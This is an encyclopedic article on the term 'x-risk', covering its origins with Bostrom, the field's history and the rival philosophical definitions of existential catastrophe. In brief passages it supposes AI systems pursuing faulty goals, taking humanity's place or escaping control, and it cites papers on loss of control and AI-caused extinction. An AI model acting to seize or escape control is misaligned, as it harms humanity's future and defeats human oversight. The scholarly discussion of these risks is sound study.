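# "X-risk": what the label for existential risk covers, from AI to other fast-advancing technologies, and the dispute over grouping them

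## Where the label "x-risk" comes from

An existential risk, or "x-risk" for short, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Writers apply the label most often to artificial intelligence, but also to engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and several other technologies. The definition depends on how bad and how lasting the worst outcome would be, regardless of its cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" at the start of this century, in a paper that circulated early on among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed the current limits of the human body and mind.

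People worried about the end of humanity before they had this term for it, but the worry is more recent than one might expect. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) point out that the old flood myths and religious apocalypses invariably end with humanity surviving, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea of total, irreversible extinction from natural causes depended on accepting that a species could die out at all, which scientists largely rejected until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. In *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a Hear This Idea article based on a podcast interview, Moynihan, a historian of ideas, adds that an apocalypse happens for a reason, as a judgement, whereas extinction would be an accident, after which the rest of the universe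 would carry on as before.

After 1945, nuclear weapons made the worry about human extinction more concrete. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded a society against "nuclear omnicide", a term that did not catch on. Most of these efforts started from a single danger. Isaac Asimov had surveyed many dangers in a 1979 book, but Bostrom added a defined category that included any danger with a bad enough outcome.

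### The grid of 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from ordinary misfortunes and described the size of any risk by its scope (the number of people at risk), its intensity (how badly each would suffer), and its probability (the best current estimate of the chance that the harm occurs). He plotted scope against intensity in a grid of six cells and put one example in each of the first five.

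| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

An endurable misfortune is one that the victims can recover from or find ways to live with. For a single person, "terminal" covers permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as well as death, and for a people it includes permanent enslavement. The term is equally broad in the global row, so humanity could suffer a terminal outcome and still be alive.

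The last cell contained the letter X instead of an example. Bostrom called the risks that belong there "existential risks" and defined them as those where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Some very large disasters fall outside the category. A world war with conventional weapons would be a global endurable risk, and so would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom also left out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though he noted that it might well be terminal for the targeted cities. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. He set the sixth cell apart because people have learned to handle earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, which can't work for a disaster that ends or cripples the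 whole species. He wrote that, measured against humanity's whole future, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", the phrase from which Beard and Torres later took their title.

The grid has no axis for probability. Before the first atomic test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk, because he held that a risk exists whenever people must assign the bad outcome some probability given what they know at the time. A danger can therefore belong in the X cell even if it is very unlikely or later turns out to have been impossible.

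In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Bostrom expanded the grid with an intensity level below "endurable", called "imperceptible", and a scope level above "global", called "transgenerational". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots, published the transcript as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). The loss of one beetle species is imperceptible but transgenerational, because it goes unnoticed but is permanent. Bostrom gave the name "global catastrophic risk" to a cluster of four cells at the severe end of the grid and reserved "existential" for the extreme corner. He kept ageing out of that corner because, although it may kill everyone now alive, which makes it global and terminal, later generations could still find a cure. The 2002 paper had covered this point in a parenthesis, which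 said that a global risk affects humankind "and our successors". The new row made the point explicit, but the wording of the definition didn't change.

### The short form

The abbreviation came later than the term, and apparently from the people around Bostrom. When Bostrom (2001) announced a draft of *Existential Risks* in May 2001 on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, he used only the long form. The earliest "x-risk" in the sources consulted is in the subject line of an email from 5 July 2006, "[x-risk] Gilbert: Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals". The sociologist James Hughes sent it to a transhumanist list "for discussion of existential risks", and Tyler Emerson forwarded it to another mailing list the same day. The bracketed tag seems to have been the label of Hughes's list, since *Starting global risk discussion*, an undated post on the web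 forum LessWrong, also uses the tag to identify it. The email, which was not about AI, passed on a newspaper column by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert about why people fear terrorism more than global warming.

Fourteen months later, IEET, which Hughes and Bostrom had founded together, put "X-Risk" in the headline of its transcript of the 2006 talk, although Bostrom spoke only of existential risks in the talk. The entry *x-risk* in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, gives that headline as its earliest citation. The e-mail is older, and there may well be earlier uses, because a tag on a mailing list suggests that its readers already knew what it meant.

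It is unclear why the label uses an x. None of the sources consulted traces the letter to the X in Bostrom's grid or to the sound of the word "existential". Wiktionary's entry for *x-risk* describes it only as an "Initialism of existential risk", though a strict initialism would begin with an e.

### Who took the term up

Beard and Torres divide the history of the field, up to 2020, into three "waves", which they liken to the paradigms described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The waves are bodies of work that differ in their definitions, motivating values, methods and ways of classifying risks.

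Transhumanism drove the first wave, in the years after 2000, and clearly influenced the 2002 paper. In that paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds and defined three of them in terms of "posthumanity", the enhanced condition he hoped humans would reach. In a "crunch", for example, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. Bostrom founded the main institution of these years, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005, partly to study existential risks. It closed in 2024.

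The second wave came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and which grew quickly after 2009. Many of its members came to hold longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. Bostrom had already made a related argument in his paper *Astronomical Waste*, to which LessWrong's wiki page *Existential risk* traces the forum's interest in the subject. The paper compares settling other star systems late, which loses the lives people would have lived there in the meantime, with never settling them, which loses all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reasoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that someone who wants to maximise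 total welfare can simplify that goal to "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion depends on counting possible future lives in full, which many people decline to do. For those who accepted it, the category Bostrom had used to sort disasters became a candidate for the most important cause in the world.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Two years later he was one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The actor Alan Alda chaired the institute's launch panel, which included a Nobel laureate in physics and two geneticists. A September 2014 article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, quoted by Word Spy, put Tallinn's giving at about $500,000 a year.

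The abbreviation moved into general journalism by the same route. Most of the early examples in the two dictionaries come from effective altruists and AI safety forums, or from reporters writing about them. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute in California, used it in a LessWrong post on reducing existential risk from AI. In 2015 Dylan Matthews used it in *Vox*, in a sceptical report from an effective altruism conference where he found that talk of X-risks had crowded out much else. Moynihan's 2020 history of the idea of human extinction has *X-Risk* as its main title.

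Beard and Torres say the third wave developed as the field came into contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers focus more on how global systems fail and less on ethics. Beard works at the Cambridge centre, so this is partly a participant's view of where the field was heading. Beard and Torres also say that the waves are not schools, that none replaced the one before, and that many scholars have moved between them without feeling any great change of mind. Still, the scheme helps to explain why people who use the same term can disagree about what it is for. A transhumanist of 2002, an effective altruist of 2015 and a disaster researcher of 2020 could all have said that they worked on existential risk, but each would have had a different reason for working on it.

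### What people mean when they say it

In everyday use the word has at least three meanings, and speakers slide between them without notice.

"X-risk" can mean a probability. The philosopher Toby Ord puts "total existential risk" over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, in estimates that Hear This Idea reprints. In this sense the word has no plural, and x-risk can go up or down.

The label can also mean a source of danger, and in that sense it has a plural. In a 2012 post, Muehlhauser discusses the view that AI is "the most pressing x-risk". Matthews considered which x-risk was the most threatening and chose global pandemics.

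And it can mean a field of work, or the people in it. Tallinn told the *Chronicle* that he wanted to push the "X-risk ecosystem" forward, and a commenter under *Starting global risk discussion* asked for a bibliography of "X-risk literature". (In machine-learning optimisation "X-risk" is also an unrelated technical term, for a family of training objectives that score each data point by comparing it with many others.)

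Confusing the first two meanings does the most harm in argument. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals depart from what people intend. These are his subjective estimates, and others would give very different ones. Both dangers are x-risks in the sense of a source, but by his figures AI is a hundred times likelier to cause such a catastrophe. An asteroid impact, at about 1 in 1,000,000, is on the same list. Calling AI an x-risk therefore doesn't commit someone to any particular probability, just as Bostrom didn't commit to one when he counted the atomic test of 1945 as an x-risk. Another mistake is to use "existential risk" for the disaster itself rather than the chance of it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a Convergence Analysis post on the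 Effective Altruism Forum, aims to separate such notions. It concedes that the distinctions are "arguably obvious" but says that people often overlook them.

The abbreviation has also narrowed in use. Word Spy defines an x-risk as "A danger that could lead to human extinction", which omits the second half of Bostrom's definition. Guthmann (2022), in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, suspects that people sometimes say "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk because they want a short term and extinction risk has no abbreviation of its own. The LessWrong page keeps the wider sense and gives as examples both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism, under which billions of people might still live.

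## Extinction, lost potential or lost expected value: the rival definitions

The simplest meaning of "x-risk" is extinction, but most researchers want a wider sense and disagree about how to state it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves tests the candidate definitions on invented cases. She defines the catastrophe rather than the risk of it.

### Extinction alone

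Greaves starts with the simplest definition, in which an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. The definition has to be limited to premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only from the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain to support life. If humans lasted until then, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision.

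"The human species" is also too narrow. Our descendants might evolve into a different species, or AI might take our place. Greaves thinks that neither need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and highly sentient, the two properties she thinks make humans special. The definition also cannot require this life to stay on Earth, because people could leave a ruined Earth and flourish on other planets. But it does need some reference to Earth, because the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation in a distant galaxy would not make up for the loss of everything that began here. Greaves ends up with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

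Greaves's wording includes "sentient", while Bostrom's definitions mention only intelligent life, by which he means life capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If machines without conscious experience replaced humanity, that would be an extinction by Greaves's definition. Intelligent life in Bostrom's sense would continue, so he has to count the outcome as some other kind of existential catastrophe. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means in talk of human extinction, argues that such choices depend on what people value about humans.

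Even the repaired definition leaves out cases that worry people just as much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime became inescapable, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Greaves adds a case in which extreme climate change permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't make humanity die out any sooner.

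### Why permanence carries the weight

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Bostrom (2013) quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the war that kills everyone would also prevent nearly all of the history that people might have had.

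Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, each living about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. That figure leaves out any settlement of space. A war that killed 99% of today's population of a little over 8 billion would kill about 8 billion people. A war that killed everyone would kill some 80 million more and also prevent those 10^16 lives, over a million times as many as the 99% war would kill.

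The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 1% instead lived at subsistence level and never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, Greaves would count the outcome as an existential catastrophe, though not an extinction. The same war, with the same number of dead, could therefore be an existential catastrophe or not, depending on what happened over the following centuries. That is why Bostrom, Ord and Greaves define the category without setting any number of deaths.

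Most people who aren't philosophers don't share Parfit's judgement. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The participants thought that human extinction needed to be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. How much future lives should count is a dispute about values, but people who give them little weight have less reason to want a separate category for permanent losses.

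### Lost potential

Researchers most often cite Bostrom's 2013 definition, under which an existential risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to do drastic and permanent damage to "its potential for desirable future development". His 2002 definition did not say that the extinction had to be premature or that the lost development had to be desirable. Bostrom also redrew his grid, so the X now marks risks of "crushing" severity and "pan-generational" scope. Crushing means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, and pan-generational means affecting all, or almost all, future generations.

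Ord's definition is shorter. Convergence Analysis quotes him as defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't mention extinction because extinction destroys that potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts these catastrophes by whether they lock humanity into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

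Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but he says that an existential catastrophe must leave very little of humanity's potential. The collapse of civilisation qualifies even if a remote chance of recovery remains. Irrevocably giving up further technological progress might also qualify, even if the world stayed as it is, provided humanity's potential was far greater than its present state. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-term result may be catastrophic. An existential catastrophe can therefore happen without anybody noticing a disaster. It can also happen long before its worst effects, and for climate change Ord dates it to the point of no return.

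"Humanity" in this definition includes any new moral agents that humans might create, and Ord counts effects on animals too. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. The post considers replacing humanity's potential with the potential for value in the whole universe, but advises against it because aliens, or a later intelligent species on Earth, might produce value without us. Human extinction might then not qualify as an existential catastrophe.

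### Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom has twice divided existential risks into four classes. The names changed, and so did the yardstick behind them.

| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| **Bang:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| **Crunch:** human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
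| **Shriek:** humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way |
| **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them |

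Bostrom's 2002 scheme measured outcomes against posthumanity. In 2013 he used technological maturity instead, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The new scheme also clearly covers slow extinctions. Extinction over many centuries was hard to fit into the earlier scheme, because a "bang" had to be fairly sudden and human life continued in a "crunch".

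Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three kinds: a collapse from which humanity never recovers, a plateau somewhat above today's level, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. He finds the cycle hard to explain, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone, and each new civilisation would have to fail to learn from the ones before it. A flawed realisation can be "unconsummated", when a mature civilisation never puts its technology to good use. Bostrom's example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no consciousness. A flawed realisation can also be "ephemeral", when it begins well but is bound to decay.

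The categories in the last row of the table match only roughly. The whimpers of 2002 included a race to settle space in which competitors use up the resources they are racing for. The 2013 classification puts this under ephemeral realisation, because the flaw is already present when humanity reaches maturity. It moves another whimper, conquest by aliens, to subsequent ruination.

One technology can appear in several classes. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among the bangs because it might kill everyone. He also put it among the shrieks because it might take over and carry out its faulty goals. A world government could be a crunch if it stopped technological progress, or a shriek if it allowed progress but wasted nearly all of what progress made possible. The classes group dangers by outcome, so they give little guidance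 about which ones have similar causes.

The two schemes also differ on whether extinction must be bad to count. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that is fairly benign according to some theories of value. He called extinction and stagnation purely descriptive classes, whereas identifying a flawed realisation or a ruination requires a judgement about what is valuable. Under the 2013 scheme, a contented world that never approached technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe by definition, which not everyone will accept.

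### What "potential" means

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case that the 2013 definition doesn't settle, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent a regime that is certain to last. But if humanity did escape and recover, the loss of potential would not have been permanent. They think the problem is that potential comes in degrees, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

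Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. By that definition, a takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape wouldn't reduce humanity's potential, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not reduce it. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible.

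Potential could also mean how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best course of action available to it. Ord considers this reading in a note. Greaves rejects it. She argues that people fear a permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to follow the best course once it is in place, so a measure that assumes humanity will do so leaves out much of the danger. That leaves her with expected value itself, and she concludes that the definition would be less confusing if it said "expected value".

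In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter preferred "potential" to "expected value" because it works across many systems of values and means more in practice. Another worried about small chances of enormous gains. If most of the future's expected value lay in a slim chance of settling the galaxy, an event that removed this chance would be an existential catastrophe, even if the likeliest future hardly changed. Someone replied that this was the kind of loss Bostrom had in mind. This describes Bostrom's view fairly, but it won't reassure anyone who finds the result strange.

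### Value actually lost, or expected value lost

Before turning to expected value, Greaves considers a simpler test based on hindsight, in which an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This test can count even trivial actions as existential catastrophes, because they can have vast effects. Suppose you help someone across a road, and the delay slightly changes who meets whom and which children are later born. A century later, one of the people who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship.

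Greaves calls this verdict "arguably a little strange" but doesn't think it refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and not helping might equally have led to a dictatorship, so the verdict is no reason to leave pedestrians stranded. She also considers a rule that counts only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami. That rule would exclude the road-crossing, but it would also exclude the central examples, because most of what would be lost in an early extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the long future afterwards.

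A more promising repair is to count only losses that are reasonably predictable from the event. Greaves says that anyone who goes this far may as well use expected value. Her test compares the expected value of the future on present evidence, E, with its expected value if event C happened, E(C), and if humanity went extinct at once but painlessly, E(X). The event is an existential catastrophe if

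E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. The comparison with painless extinction leaves out any value that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens.

The choice of definition matters when a takeover is probably permanent. Suppose the future is worth 100 units without a takeover, and immediate, painless extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. It has a 90% chance of lasting for good, which would leave a future worth 5 units, and a 10% chance of falling soon enough for humanity to recover fully, which would leave the future at 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 units, which is 85.5% less than without it.

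| Test | If the regime lasts | If the regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| Value actually lost | Catastrophe: 95% lost | No catastrophe: nothing lost |
| Expected value lost, α = 50% | Catastrophe: 85.5% lost | Catastrophe: 85.5% lost |
| Expected value lost, α = 90% | No catastrophe: 85.5% lost | No catastrophe: 85.5% lost |
| Best future still possible | No catastrophe: best future still worth 100 | No catastrophe: best future still worth 100 |

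If only actual losses count, nobody can be sure on the day of the takeover whether it is an existential catastrophe, though people could still say that it probably is and would have just as much reason to prevent it. With expected value, the answer is available at once and later events don't change it, but it can depend on the threshold α. With these numbers, the takeover qualifies at α = 50% if the chance of escape is below about 47%, and at α = 90% if it is below about 5%. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape, the counterexample to the "best future" reading, qualifies at both thresholds because the expected loss is about 94%.

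Expected value can fall more than once. If the regime later found a way to rule out any escape, the expected value of the future would drop from 14.5 units to 5, a loss of about 66% of what remained. At the 50% threshold, this would be a second existential catastrophe under the same regime, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord say of their example. If people overthrew the regime instead, the expected value would jump from 14.5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Their main historical example of one is the origin of life. They call the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope".

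### Bad news and real losses

A definition that uses expected value needs to specify whose probabilities it uses, and careless choices give odd results. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent with advanced AI. People outside the inner circle still hope to overthrow it until they discover the truth. Suppose they had put the chance of permanence at 20%. With the same values as before, the discovery lowered their expected value from 81 units (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100) to 5. By that arithmetic the discovery was an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened.

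Commenters in the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's proposal raised the same objection. One said the proposal implied that people should avoid looking into existential risks. One of the two authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this problem. When asked what those were, the author suggested something like an average over many hypothetical observers, which a critic dismissed as "garbage in, garbage out".

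Greaves's own solution separates what an event reveals from what it causes. She uses evidential probabilities, those the available evidence supports, and what philosophers call counterfactual imaging, which means working out how the future would go if the event happened, while holding fixed everything the event doesn't cause. Evidence about a dictatorship can't make it permanent, so under this method the discovery leaves the chance of permanence at 20% and the expected value at 81, and is not a catastrophe. The takeover is still a catastrophe, because it causes the loss.

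If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew about it, the evidence available in 2023 would already include it. The takeover would then make no further difference to expected value, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition. Greaves suggests saying that it was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence available before it happened. An alternative is to use the objective chances found in ordinary descriptions of world events, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. This handles both the secret dictatorship and the old one, but it requires choosing which level of description supplies the chances. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities and accepts that others may reasonably choose differently.

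### Whether to add descriptive conditions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition, one without words like "value" or "desirable", might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings. She isn't persuaded, and notes that the only purely descriptive definitions available cover extinction alone. But she sees a use for adding some descriptive conditions to a value-based definition, and the one she adopts is permanence.

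Her reason comes from a deliberately unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in an early extinction, yet the case looks nothing like the dangers that people in the field worry about. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

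Adding "permanent" could bring back the problem of the regime with a slight chance of escape. If the word means that no recovery ever comes, nobody can apply the definition until the regime has fallen or humanity has died out. In a footnote, she points to a better reading, in which a loss is permanent if it affects the expected value of the future from every later date onwards. The takeover in the numerical example meets this condition because it immediately worsens the outlook for every later century, while the sadist's crime does not because it leaves the outlook from 2200 onwards unchanged.

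Greaves mentions that a definition could also require the risk to come from a particular source, such as badly managed new technology. The definition would then be more informative but would cover fewer cases.

Recent papers on AI use several of these ideas. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts Ord's definition and uses it to separate "strict" loss of control over AI, which is impossible to contain, from lesser forms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts three endpoints as existential catastrophe: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any meaningful influence over their future. It argues that a death count cannot measure how severe such outcomes are.

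*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a formula much like Greaves's. It compares how well things go with an AI agent against two benchmarks, the value expected if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The agent's performance is catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the first benchmark towards the second. In the paper's toy example the benchmarks are about 7.8 and 0, so an AI that left things at 3.9 or less would be catastrophic to a degree of at least one half. A robot that knocks over a vase also makes things worse, but its degree would be close to zero.

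Their formula does not require the loss to be permanent, and it discounts the future. At the toy example's discount rate, a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about half a per cent of its undiscounted value, so the distant future that mattered most to Parfit would count for almost nothing. A lower discount rate would weaken this effect.

Any threshold also leaves some very large losses outside the category. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that the rule assumes most outcomes are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many outcomes lie in between, people could do a great deal of good or harm without changing existential risk. For example, if locked-in values or institutions left the future worth 60 instead of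 100 in the units used above, that would not be an existential catastrophe even at the 50% threshold. On Bostrom's lowest count of future lives, the loss would be equivalent to 4 million billion lives.

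## Whether the category depends on disputed values

Suppose humanity lives on Earth for another billion years, sustainably and fairly, but never gets much beyond today's technology. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that Bostrom's scheme classes this future as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction by nuclear war, because it falls short of technological maturity. Bostrom considers permanent stagnation to be of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

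Whether anything has gone wrong in this world depends on what one counts as a loss. It would contain 10^16 lives, Bostrom's estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth. If humanity settled other star systems, he estimates at least 10^34 years of human life, or about 10^32 lives of a century each. Someone who adds up lives would conclude that the Earth-bound future achieves at most a ten-quadrillionth of what was possible. Someone who agrees on every fact, but cares how well people live and not how many of them there are, might see no loss at all.

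### Three views behind the definition

Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind Bostrom's definition the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three views. Transhumanists see value in posthuman ways of living, for example as cyborgs or simulated minds. Total utilitarians believe people should maximise total well-being, so creating a happy person counts for as much as giving the same happiness to someone already alive. Strong longtermists believe that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. The views support one another. A transhumanist expects future lives to be extraordinarily good, a total utilitarian adds up the well-being in all of them, and a strong longtermist concludes that protecting them can matter more than helping people today.

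They argue that the dominant definitions of existential risk assume these views, that few people hold all three, and that researchers who speak for humanity should not rely on one unrepresentative set of values while moral questions remain unsettled. They therefore want researchers to define the subject differently. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

The first premise fits Bostrom well. He writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe, and he calculates the stakes by assuming that the value of lives adds up regardless of when people live. But Cremer and Kemp overstate his view when they say he counts anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure. Bostrom would count humanity's eventual end as a success if humanity had first realised "a reasonably large part" of its potential.

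The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. The first survey covers only philosophers, and the second shows who joins the association but not how many people would accept its ideas, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledge nobody knows.

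The survey by Schubert and colleagues is more useful here. In one American sample, 78% of participants called human extinction bad. The same people were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. A total utilitarian would answer 7. A British sample compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The table covers participants who ranked these outcomes in the expected order, and gives the share who saw a greater difference between the two catastrophes than between no catastrophe and the smaller one.

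| What participants read | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% |
| A promise that this future would be long and better in every way | 77% |

Most people evidently don't share the longtermist's judgement at first, but many do after reading a description of a long and good future. Schubert and colleagues say that lay views may be "relatively unstable". The good future in their questionnaire had no wars, no crime and far less suffering, but nothing posthuman, so the answers aren't evidence of support for transhumanism.

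The third premise matters more as the field gains influence. Cremer and Kemp mention a report by the UN Secretary-General that refers to existential risks, and a think tank that passes researchers' advice to the British government. They propose separating four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the causes of global catastrophes, and the causes of human extinction. Researchers could then study the two sets of causes without first agreeing on the ethics. Greaves keeps the value-based definition but reaches a similar division. She suggests that the definition could prompt separate, less value-laden studies of particular events, such as AI locking in a bad state of the world. For example, a political scientist can study what would make a dictatorship permanent without deciding how bad that would be.

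### Leaving "potential" open

Ord's definition doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is very low, and then begin a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether they have reached safety until they know which losses count. Ord treats an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and they ask why someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality would see a future without agriculture or cities that way. They also think abstract wording can hide a researcher's values. In that respect they prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition, because readers can see his values and allow for them.

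Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that, since our present ideas about value may be wrong, we should preserve humanity's ability to work out what is valuable and to act on it. Extinction or an inescapable tyranny would destroy that ability, whatever turned out to be valuable. This argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but it applies less well to the contented Earth, where people could go on thinking about ethics for a billion years and would lack only the technology to act on some of their conclusions.

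Bostrom admits that his concept is "in part an evaluative notion" and compares it to democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but some borderline cases require a political judgement. Cremer and Kemp likewise accept that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter. The disagreement is therefore mostly about borderline cases, though these can affect policy. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else may see it as a precaution. Cremer and Kemp also mention Bostrom's later argument that preventing some catastrophes might require extreme surveillance and policing, which some people will welcome and others will find appalling. Bostrom had warned in 2013 that monitoring everyone could lead to a permanent repressive regime, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

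### Torres and the charge of neglect

Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field, once defended the wide category. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticised Bostrom's grid for mixing space and time on one axis, which left no cell for a survivable mutation that passes from one person to all their descendants. But Torres still counted some survivable disasters as existential, arguing that a permanent, repressive world regime could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as extinction.

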